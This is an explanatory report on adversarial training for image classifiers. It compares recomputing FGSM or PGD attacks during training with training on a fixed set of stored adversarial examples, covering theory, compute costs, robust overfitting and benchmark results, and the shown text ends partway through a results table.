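# Adversarial Training: Recomputing Attacks During Training or Training on a Fixed Set of Generated Examples

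## Adversarial examples and the two ways of training on them

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine learning model harder to attack. Developers attack their own model, then train it to give the right answer on the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers, where an attacker can make the model mislabel a picture, for example as an ostrich, with changes too slight for a person to notice.

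The defender can either rerun the attack throughout training, each time against the current model, or run it once, store the altered inputs and train on the stored set. People call both procedures "adversarial training", but a model trained with one can withstand a fresh attack that defeats a model trained with the other.

### How an attack on a classifier works

A classifier takes an input, such as a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, and gives each possible label a probability. The loss measures how bad that answer is for one labelled input. It is near zero when the correct label gets nearly all the probability, and it grows as that label's share shrinks. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, in small steps that lower the average loss. The gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight) gives the direction of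 each step.

An attacker keeps the weights fixed, takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss. If the loss rises enough, the model picks a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these altered images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and sample they tested, they found a misclassified near-copy that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on pixels that run from 0 to 1) made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

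Why should such small changes do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put it down to addition. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of *n* pixel values. The attacker adds a small amount ε (epsilon) to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. The sum then rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

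where *m* is the average size of a weight. No pixel has moved by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of pixels, and even an MNIST image has 784 of them. Random noise mostly cancels itself out in the same sum. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error went to 99% error when each pixel could move by a quarter of the range from black to white. Deep networks aren't linear, of course. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and the attack they derived from that argument does work on deep networks.

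### What the attacker may do, and how to score the defence

Researchers must define "a small change" exactly before they can test a defence against it. The perturbation set is the set of all changes the attacker may make to a given input. For images, the attacker may usually change every pixel at once, each by at most ε in either direction. Papers measure ε on different scales. Goodfellow and colleagues' ε of 0.25 is for MNIST pixels between 0 and 1, while Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested values from 2 to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Other kinds of data need different perturbation sets. For example, an attacker disguising a malicious program can change it a great deal, as long as it still does its harm.

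The perturbation set is one part of the threat model, which also includes the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or a particular one) and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defence without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, because nobody has defined what would count as breaking it.

Two cases of attacker knowledge matter most here. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and computes gradients through them. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on another model and tries them on the target. Transfer attacks work more often than one might expect, though not always. Szegedy and colleagues built examples that one small MNIST network got wrong every time. A smaller network of the same type got 20.3% of them wrong, and a classifier with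 a rather different design got only 2.7% wrong.

A defended model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it gets right. Its robust accuracy is ideally the share of inputs that it gets right under every change in the perturbation set. Checking every allowed change is usually infeasible, so researchers run a named attack and report the share of inputs that the model still gets right. This figure can overestimate the ideal robust accuracy but not underestimate it, because an attack, especially a weak one, may miss changes that would cause errors.

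Two attacks come up again and again. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, computes a new gradient at each, and clips the result back into the perturbation set if it falls outside. The extra steps make the attack stronger. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM images gave an undefended network an error rate of 63% to 69%, while an iterative attack that pushed each image towards the least likely label succeeded more than 99% of the time.

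### The two procedures

With an attack in hand, the defender can call it inside the training loop. This report's name for that is in-loop training:

```
start with random weights w
repeat until training ends:
    take a batch of inputs x with labels y
    x_adv = attack(x, y, w)          # w as it is now
    change w to lower loss(w, x_adv, y)
```

Or the defender can call the attack before the loop begins, which is fixed-set training:

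```
take a finished model with weights v
for every input x with label y in the training data:
    store attack(x, y, v)            # v never changes
start with random weights w
repeat until training ends:
    take a batch from the original data and the stored examples
    change w to lower the loss on that batch
```

The two methods differ in which weights they pass to the attack. In-loop training passes the current weights *w*, so the altered copy of a given image at step 50,000 generally differs from the copy at step 1. Fixed-set training passes the fixed weights *v*, so the copy never changes. This matters because the directions that raise the loss shift as the model's weights change. A stored example can become harmless to the model being trained while other changes within the same perturbation set still cause errors. For that model, the stored set is a transfer attack, meaning an attack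 computed on a different network.

Either procedure can use PGD, mix clean inputs into its batches, or run the attack inside the training loop, so none of these details distinguishes the two. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) trained a private copy of Magika, a file-type classifier, on adversarial examples generated afresh for every batch. But it ran the attack against the public release of Magika, whose weights did not change. Because the attack never used the private copy's weights, this method belongs with fixed-set training.

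Some attacks don't use the model's weights at all. *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) studies forecasts of electricity demand, and one of its attacks rescales the input data by preset parameters. The researchers generated their examples once, "before the first iteration", to save time. Rerunning the rescaling attack against the current model would add little, because the attack doesn't depend on the model.

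### The earliest work already refreshed its examples

Researchers updated their training examples from the start. In the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of them, mixed it into the training data throughout, and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new ones. At any moment some of the pool was out of date, but all of it was meant to be replaced.

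They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, not security. A small MNIST network trained this way got below 1.2% test error, against 1.6% with weight decay alone (a standard penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, another standard technique. Accuracy improved only when they also made adversarial versions of the outputs passed between layers and kept a separate pool for each layer. Each example required a computationally intensive optimisation, which made extensive experiments hard.

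FGSM removed that obstacle, since it needs only one extra gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues put the attack straight into the quantity that training minimises:

½ · loss(w, x, y) + ½ · loss(w, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss), y)

The gradient in the second term depends on *w*, so every update to the weights changes the adversarial examples too. In their words, "we continually update our supply of adversarial examples", so that each new batch is aimed at the network as it stands at that step. (The full min-max formulation, in which the attack searches for the worst allowed change, came later.)

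On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% for an ordinarily trained network to 17.9% for the adversarially trained one. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate almost unchanged, at 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the control. So the gain came from using the gradient to choose the changes, not merely from training on noisier digits.

The 17.9% error rate is best read as a historical result, because Goodfellow and colleagues scored the network with the same single-step attack they had trained it on. Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot (2017) later showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that single-step training can teach a model to produce weak perturbations instead of resisting strong ones. The 2014 results also contain a faint sign of a problem. Examples transferred from the original, undefended network gave the new one a 19.6% error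 rate, slightly more than fresh white-box examples did. Carlini and colleagues write in their checklist that a transfer attack should succeed less often than a white-box one, but the gap here is under two percentage points and proves nothing on its own. The network's average confidence on its mistakes was still 81.4%.

### Why one phrase covers both

Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 paper uses both senses of adversarial training. Its introduction defines the term as "injecting adversarial examples into the training set", which could also describe training on a stored set. Two sections later, they add that new examples must be generated at every step, and their algorithm generates half of each batch "using current state of the network". The full paper makes their method clear, but a reader who relied only on the short definition could train on a fixed set instead.

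Some researchers trained on a fixed set of generated examples, and at first they distinguished this from recomputing attacks during training. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) called its method "adversarial re-training", ran one round of it, and said that ideally one would repeat it for each newly trained network. By 2018 the distinction had blurred. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper on a widely used software library from IBM, uses the heading "Adversarial Training" for code that "statically enhances the training set" with attack samples and then fits the classifier. The library's current documentation, *art.defences.trainer*, describes a class that alters part of each batch during training. If a user gives the same class an attack aimed at a different model, it uses transferred examples instead.

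Official guidance doesn't settle which method "adversarial training" refers to. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines it in its taxonomy of attacks as using examples "generated iteratively during training", which is the in-loop sense. *Input threats*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, says that "adversarial examples are generated" first and then added to the training set. Yet its example is the PGD training of Madry and colleagues, who reran their attack throughout training.

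Some researchers use separate names for the two methods. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls the pair "offline" and "online" adversarial training, and *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) calls them "pre-generated" and "on-the-fly". None of these labels has become standard, and two papers from October 2025 use "adversarial training" without a qualifier to mean different things. *NatGVD*, which introduces an attack on models that look for security flaws in source code, uses the phrase for adding thousands of the attack's stored outputs to the training set. *MemLoss* assumes that conventional adversarial training discards its examples after each pass through the data, and presents keeping them as its novelty.

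Knowing that a paper used a strong attack such as PGD also does little to show which way it trained. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) and *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) both report adversarial training with PGD. In the work on collimators, which are parts of a particle accelerator, the researchers fine-tuned a model on PGD examples generated during training. In the education work, the researchers used PGD and FGSM to generate sets of new data points for each course, then added them to the original training data.

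Confusing the two methods can also make adversarial training look worse than it is. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) defines adversarial training as adding known adversarial examples and retraining. The retrained model resisted about 90% of the known examples, but new ones were easy to find, and the researchers concluded that adversarial training is "a never-ending defense". That conclusion is fair for the procedure they tested, but it provides little evidence about in-loop training, which they did not test.

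To tell which method a paper used, a reader needs to know whose weights the attack used and whether those weights were still changing. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compares the two methods. The researchers trained one small neural network on clean data plus ten PGD copies generated from a frozen model, and another with PGD inside the training loop. On clean inputs, the fixed-set network did slightly better, 78.6 to 77.5 on their accuracy score. They then generated new attacks against each trained network. At ε = 0.2, the in-loop network scored 75.6 and the fixed-set network scored 13.2. They kept only averages for the fixed-set runs, so the spread between runs is unknown, but a gap of more than 60 points is unlikely to be noise.

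## Recomputing the attack at every training step

Goodfellow and colleagues recomputed their adversarial examples for every batch, but they built one particular attack, FGSM, into their training loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first defined the goal as a model that withstands every change in the perturbation set, then looked for an attack good enough to train with. Most in-loop training of image classifiers still follows their approach.

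### The min-max objective

Write *w* for the model's weights, *x* for an input with label *y*, δ for a change to that input and *S* for the perturbation set. The defender's problem is then

min over w of ρ(w), where ρ(w) = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches, for one input and one setting of the weights, for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The average covers all the inputs the model might receive. The outer minimisation is training, which searches for weights that make this average worst-case loss small.

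The formula is appealing because it doesn't depend on a particular attack. If ρ(w) is close to zero, the loss is small under every allowed change to nearly every input, so an attacker who stays inside *S* can't do much, whatever method they use. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the worst-case changes to the inputs depend on the weights, and a defender who follows the formula has to recompute the attack whenever the weights change.

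Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the defender has to approximate it with an attack. If the attack misses the worst change, training lowers the loss on a weaker change instead of the worst-case loss. FGSM approximates the inner problem in one step, and it does so badly at the ε used below. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks classified no examples correctly under PGD.

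### One training step, pixel by pixel

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximisation with PGD. For each image in the batch, the attack starts at a random point in the perturbation set and then repeats

x_next = clip( x_now + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(w, x_now, y)) )

where α is the step size. The clipping puts any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back on the boundary (and keeps it within the range of real pixel values).

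Their settings for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, were ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps, on the scale from 0 to 255. Take a pixel with an original value of 120, so that the attacker may move it anywhere from 112 to 128. The random start and the gradient signs here are made up, but the arithmetic is PGD's:

| Step | Sign of gradient | Before clipping | After clipping |
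|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | | | 125 |
| 1 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 4 | − | 124 | 124 |
| 5 | + | 126 | 126 |
| 6 | + | 128 | 128 |
| 7 | + | 130 | 128 |

The sign can flip halfway through because all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) move at once. Once the others have moved, raising this one may no longer raise the loss. FGSM would have computed the sign once, at the original image, and moved the value straight to 112 or 128. PGD's seven steps of 2 add up to 14, so it can move a value across most of the 16-unit range and change direction on the way.

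The weights stay fixed during those seven steps, and training then adjusts them slightly to lower the loss on the attacked image. Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had also included clean ones. Mądry's group ran PGD from just one random start per image in each pass over the data, because training makes many passes and each uses a new start.

### Why the weight update should help, and when it doesn't

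That last step lowers the loss at the attacked image just found, but the defender wants to lower the *maximum* loss over all allowed changes. Once the weights move, the maximum may be at a different image.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation from 1967, deals with this worry under certain conditions. Suppose that the loss is smooth in the weights and that exactly one change δ* attains the maximum. Then

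gradient of [ max over δ of loss(w, x + δ, y) ] = gradient of loss(w, x + δ*, y)

with both gradients taken with respect to *w*. For very small moves of the weights, the worst-case loss behaves just like the loss at δ*, so the defender can treat the attacked image as ordinary training data.

Real networks break these conditions. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the loss has kinks where it isn't differentiable. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds local maxima, not certified global ones. They treated a local maximum as the true maximum of some smaller region inside *S*, in which case the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region, a much weaker guarantee than the original. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*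 (2023) gives a case where a wrong solution to the inner problem produces a weight gradient of zero, so the weights don't change. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) argues that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact, but that the training still works well in practice.

The remaining condition is that only one change attains the maximum. Mądry and colleagues included a corollary without this condition, which claimed that a step against the gradient at *any* maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate.

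The mistake is in the proof of the corollary. Mądry and colleagues showed that moving the weights along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and inferred that moving them the opposite way lowers it. That inference holds for a smooth function but not for a maximum of several functions that tie, because both directions can raise the maximum.

A made-up case (simpler than a neural network, and not Latorre and colleagues' own) shows how. Say the model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both at zero, and the attacker has only two allowed changes:

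- loss under change 1 = 1 + 2a + b
- loss under change 2 = 1 − 2a + b

Both losses equal 1, so the two changes are equally bad. Suppose the attack returns change 1. Its gradient is (2, 1), and a training step at learning rate 0.1 moves the weights to *a* = −0.2 and *b* = −0.1. The loss under change 1 falls to 0.5, but the loss under change 2 rises to 1.3, so the worst-case loss increases. A smaller learning rate makes this increase smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Lowering *b* alone would have reduced both losses.

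Running the attack again returns change 2, since that is now the worst, and the next training step moves the weights to a = 0 and b = −0.2, where both losses are 0.8. In this example, recomputing the attack repaired the damage one step later. If the defender had stored change 1 and kept training on it, the loss under change 2 would have kept rising.

Such a repair isn't guaranteed in general. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) models adversarial training as a game in which attacker and defender take turns making their best reply. It proves that the play may never settle, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a single equilibrium, at which the classifier is provably robust. Real training takes small steps instead of complete best replies, so the proof doesn't show that practical training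 fails in this way.

Latorre and colleagues also proposed a fix, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi takes several adversarial examples for the same inputs and looks for the combination of their gradients that gives the best direction. In the two-weight case, averaging the gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1) gives (0, 1), so a descent step lowers *b* and leaves *a* unchanged.

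The corrected theory only sometimes gives better models. On CIFAR-10, *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports a faster rise in robustness early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using each batch's statistics). But plain PGD training still did better on the usual kind of network, which has ReLU and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory can't explain why. The evidence for updating the weights at the PGD point is therefore mainly experimental. In Mądry and colleagues' training curves, the loss on attacked images falls steadily.

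### Whether PGD can stand in for every gradient-based attack

Mądry and colleagues argued that a model trained against PGD should also resist other attacks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five test images. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but the losses at those points were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on the loss gradient would find changes with a much higher loss than those PGD finds. If so, a model that resists PGD would resist all such attacks, and attackers with less information, who have to transfer examples from another model, would do even worse.

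If this conjecture holds, training against PGD should also make a model largely robust to new gradient-based attacks that stay within the same perturbation set.

The restarts are weaker evidence than 100,000 runs might suggest. They all used one algorithm on one loss function, so they show that the starting point hardly matters, while an attack with a different loss or step rule could still find something that every run missed. Mądry and colleagues conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. (The many near-equal maxima are also awkward for their own corollary, which fails when maximisers tie. Whether those maxima pull the weights in conflicting directions is a separate question.)

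Later attacks test the conjecture better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, scores each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, another gradient-based attack and one that uses no gradients. Mądry and colleagues had measured 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own 20-step PGD, and RobustBench gives their method 44.04%. The two evaluations may not have used the same copy of the network, but a drop of about two points after years of work on attacks supports the conjecture. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) likewise puts the gap between a 40-step PGD attack and AutoAttack at about one point for models of this kind.

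For models trained in other ways, PGD is a much less reliable stand-in. The network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), trained with a variant of single-step FGSM, scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Attackers with less information don't always do worse, either. One RobustBench entry, which adds a new type of block to an existing robust network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% once evaluators included examples transferred from the original network. The most likely explanation is gradient masking, where the model's gradients mislead the attacker even though changes to the input that fool the model still exist.

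The conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks Mądry and colleagues had in mind, which are trained against multi-step PGD without additions that distort the gradients. It also applies only within the perturbation set. They trained an MNIST network with ε at 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply when attacks slightly exceeded that limit.

### Compute, and "free" adversarial training

Every PGD step needs a forward pass to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient. Seven steps plus the weight update therefore take eight pairs of passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack, now the common choice on CIFAR-10, takes nine times as much computation as a regular one. The factor is presumably less than eleven because the attack steps can skip the derivatives for the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues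 (2024) cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole training run in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

"Free" adversarial training, from *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), cuts the bill by using each backward pass twice. A backward pass can deliver the gradient for the pixels and the gradient for the weights together, with little extra work. PGD training throws away the weight gradient at every attack step. The free method keeps it:

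```
start with no change: delta = 0
for each batch of inputs x with labels y:
    repeat m times:
        compute the loss at x + delta
        get its gradients for w and for x in one backward pass
        change w to lower the loss
        delta = clip(delta + ε · sign(gradient for x))
```

Since the loop uses every batch *m* times in a row, the developers make *m* times fewer passes over the data, which keeps the total computation about the same as in ordinary training. The attack still follows the current model, so this is in-loop training, although the change to the image is always one weight update out of date. The free method is less robust than Mądry and colleagues' method, scoring 41.47% on RobustBench against 44.04% with the same network design.

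Wang and colleagues reduced compute in a different way, by saving the strong attack for the end of training. Their models first train for a long stage on shrunken images with one PGD step, then for a short stage on full-size images with three. On ImageNet, the final robust accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of 52.5% whether the long stage used one, two or three steps. Using only one step in the short final stage lowered it to 50.6%. Shrinking the images cut the compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. The model seems to need strong attacks late in training, but not throughout.

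### Lost accuracy and the need for larger networks

In-loop training usually makes a model worse on ordinary inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with conventionally trained ones. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 lower on ImageNet and 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. About half the comparisons use a similar network design because no figure exists for the identical one, but the CIFAR-10 gap is almost the same (7.9 points) with only exact matches. The gap shrinks with a smaller perturbation set, and was 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against a weaker type of attacker.

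Many current recipes use a loss called TRADES to control this trade-off. It adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for how far the model's prediction shifts under attack, and the developer chooses the penalty's weight. Training still includes the inner maximisation, which now searches for the change to the image that shifts the prediction most.

Part of the lost accuracy comes from networks that are too small. A robust classifier has to be right across the whole perturbation set around each image, so the boundary between two classes has to bend around all of those sets, which takes a more complicated function than separating the images themselves. Mądry and colleagues saw this most clearly on MNIST, where their smallest networks learned to classify digits well in ordinary training but assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, PGD training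 reduced a standard network's clean accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4%. A version with layers ten times as wide dropped from 95.2% to 87.3%, and was also slightly more robust (45.8% accuracy against 43.7% under 20-step PGD). Widening the network multiplies the compute again, on top of the attack steps.

### Robust overfitting

A model can memorise its training data even when it is trained on freshly attacked images at every step. Robust accuracy on the test images often peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. It is easy to miss because clean accuracy on the test images keeps improving.

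Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, tracked the decline on CIFAR-10. It began shortly after the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten, two-thirds of the way through training, and disappeared when they added 500,000 extra images labeled by another model. This suggests that the decline comes from training on too few images. Rerunning the attack changes the perturbations but not the underlying images, so the model can learn to withstand every attack on its training images and still fail on new ones. The objective is an average over all the inputs the model might meet, but training uses only a sample of them.

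The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out images peaks. On RobustBench, an early-stopped model trained with an otherwise standard PGD recipe scores 53.42%, about the same as the original TRADES model's 53.08%, though the early-stopped network is larger. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% without outside data by averaging the weights over the course of training and pasting patches of one training image into another.

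In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that the min-max objective itself is at fault because attacker and defender shouldn't optimise the same loss in opposite directions. They cite robust overfitting as a symptom. But the success of extra data suggests a more ordinary cause, a shortage of training data, and the field has pursued extra data instead. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe what is arguably the most effective remedy so far, which is to train on large numbers of synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The images are generated in advance, but training still computes a fresh attack on each one, using ten PGD steps against the current weights.

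### The leading image models in 2025 and 2026

As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table was 73.71%, from a 2024 model with 93.68% clean accuracy. The table had no entries from 2025 or 2026. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the model with the TRADES loss and 300 million synthetic images, recomputing a ten-step PGD attack at every training step. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operation to the same model after training, seemed to do better at 75.28%, but its robust accuracy fell to 73.10% under an attack adapted to that operation.

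On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% under AutoAttack in 2024, beating the previous record by 11.4 points, though their result may since have been surpassed. They trained a billion-parameter model on more than a billion captioned web images, using the one-step and then three-step PGD schedule described above. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 figures aren't comparable because ε is usually 4 for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-10.

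Both models still use an inner maximisation, and so does the newer research. The four main networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) were all trained on ImageNet with three-step PGD. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, changes how a network turns its internal features into a label, but the method is added to models that have already been adversarially trained. Huang and colleagues tested whether the features inside a diffusion model were robust enough without adversarial training. The features withstood small changes better than an ordinary classifier did, but they still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

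The leaderboard's rules favour this outcome. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation each time they classify an image, because adaptive attacks have often broken such defences and they are demanding to test properly. Huang and colleagues say this is why the competitive entries all rely on adversarial training. The table therefore shows that in-loop training leads among defences that are practical to check with a standard attack, but it doesn't show that every alternative has failed.

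Bartoldson and colleagues tried to estimate how much further the method can go by training networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality and fitting curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations with the methods of 2024, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that period's best chips. More efficient methods could shorten this a great deal, but the limit may come mostly from the attacked images rather than the networks. When people looked at the images that had fooled the best model, they often disagreed with the original label too. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy under this attack, with ε at 8, is also about 90%, because about one attacked image in ten no longer looks like what its label says.

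## Training on a fixed set of generated examples

Fixed-set training avoids running an attack at every step. But the stored inputs don't change as training updates the model's weights, which causes most of the method's failures.

### What a low loss on stored examples guarantees

Write *v* for the weights of the model that the defender attacked, and δᵥ(x) for the change that the attack found for input *x*. With one stored copy of each input, fixed-set training solves

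min over w of average over (x, y) of [ ½ · loss(w, x, y) + ½ · loss(w, x + δᵥ(x), y) ]

whereas Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective is

min over w of average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

The attack searched for a maximum over δ using the old weights *v*, and the perturbation it found, δᵥ(x), is now a constant. The fixed-set objective therefore contains no maximum over δ, and the training algorithm treats x + δᵥ(x) as another labelled image.

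The clean input and its stored copy both belong to the perturbation set, so the fixed-set loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. A high fixed-set loss therefore means that the model is vulnerable. The worst-case loss may still be large when the fixed-set loss is low, because a low fixed-set loss only limits the model's errors at the stored points (and perhaps very close to them).

In-loop training also underestimates the worst-case loss, but its next attack may find any weakness that the last update introduced. With stored examples, the gap between the training loss and the worst-case loss can keep widening for as long as training lasts, and the training curve will not show it. If a defender fine-tunes the original model, the examples are accurate at first, because *w* equals *v*, but they start to go out of date with the first update.

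### An example with two features

A made-up example shows how wide the gap can get. Suppose every input with label y = 1 is (1, 0.2), and every input with label y = −1 is (−1, −0.2). The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3. A linear model predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features. The margin is that sum times y, and it is positive when the model is right.

An undefended model with weights (1, 10) has a margin of 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. The attack moves every input to y(0.7, −0.1), where the margin is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the model gets every attacked input wrong. The defender stores those inputs and trains a new model on them, together with the clean ones. Here are two sets of weights that training could produce, with the undefended model for comparison:

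| Weights | Margin on clean inputs | Margin on stored examples | Where a fresh attack goes | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10), undefended | 3 | −0.3 | y(0.7, −0.1) | −0.3 |
| (1, −4) | 0.2 | 1.1 | y(0.7, 0.5) | −1.3 |
| (7, −1) | 6.8 | 5.0 | y(0.7, 0.5) | 4.4 |

A model with weights (1, −4) and a model with weights (7, −1) both classify all the training data correctly. When the attack is recomputed against each model, the first misclassifies every example and the second misclassifies none. A model with perfect accuracy on the stored set can therefore have a robust accuracy of 0% or 100%.

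The problem with (1, −4) is its large negative second weight. In the clean data, a positive second feature goes with label 1, but the attack reversed this in the stored examples, and the weight of −4 fits the reversed pattern. The model classifies the stored examples correctly partly because of the changes the old attack made to them. A new attack moves the second feature in the opposite direction.

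If the first weight is 1, the stored examples rule out second weights above 7, which was the old model's mistake, and the clean data rules out those below −5. Any second weight between −5 and 7 fits the training data perfectly, but a model with a second weight between −5 and −1.4 fails on every input when someone attacks it again.

Training won't necessarily end up in that range. Weights (7, −1) give the widest margin on the training data of any weights of the same length, and gradient descent on the usual logistic loss drifts towards such weights if it runs for long enough. A defender might well avoid the range by luck, but the stored data doesn't guarantee this, and accuracy on it is the same either way.

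In-loop training does settle it. For a linear model, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed, FGSM finds the true worst change, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With a positive first weight *a* and a second weight *b*, this gives

worst-case margin = a + 0.2b − 0.3(a + |b|) = 0.7a + 0.2b − 0.3|b|

If *b* is positive, the second feature's signal adds 0.2b and the attack subtracts 0.3b. If *b* is negative, both terms are negative. The best value of *b* is therefore zero, because the signal (0.2) is smaller than ε (0.3), and each training step pushes *b* towards zero whether it is positive or negative.

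In this case, adding y(0.7, 0.5) to the stored set would be enough to ensure robustness, because any linear model that classifies both attacked points correctly is robust. But storing more examples doesn't scale to inputs with many features. The worst change for a linear model is always at a corner of the perturbation set, where every feature has moved by the full ε. Two features give four corners, while an MNIST image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. For deep networks, the worst case may not be at a corner at all.

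Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved a similar result for data with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is always 1 or −1 and agrees with the label, say, 95% of the time. Each weak feature is nearly all noise, but a model that averages enough of them can predict the label almost perfectly. With 10,000 weak features, each might have an average signal of only 0.04, against noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker with an ε of 0.08 can reverse the average signal of every weak feature while barely changing the strong one.

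A linear classifier that minimises the ordinary loss on this data gets more than 99% of clean inputs right, but less than 1% under attack. One that minimises the worst-case loss relies on the strong feature and gets 95% right in both cases. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar on MNIST digits, where their adversarially trained linear classifier gave no weight to features that correlated too weakly with the label. They didn't examine fixed-set training, but a model trained on stored examples in which weak features point the wrong way can either ignore those features or use them in reverse, as in the two-feature case.

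### Retrained image classifiers under a second attack

On real images, accuracy on stored examples can be almost useless as a guide to what a new attack will do. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) started with a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 92.4% of clean test images right. They attacked it, added 50,000 adversarial images to the 50,000 original training images, and retrained it. They then measured its accuracy on adversarial images of the kind it had trained on, and tried to fool it again. They repeated this for four attacks:

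| Attack | Fooled before retraining | Accuracy on adversarial images after retraining | Fooled after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.1% | 99% |
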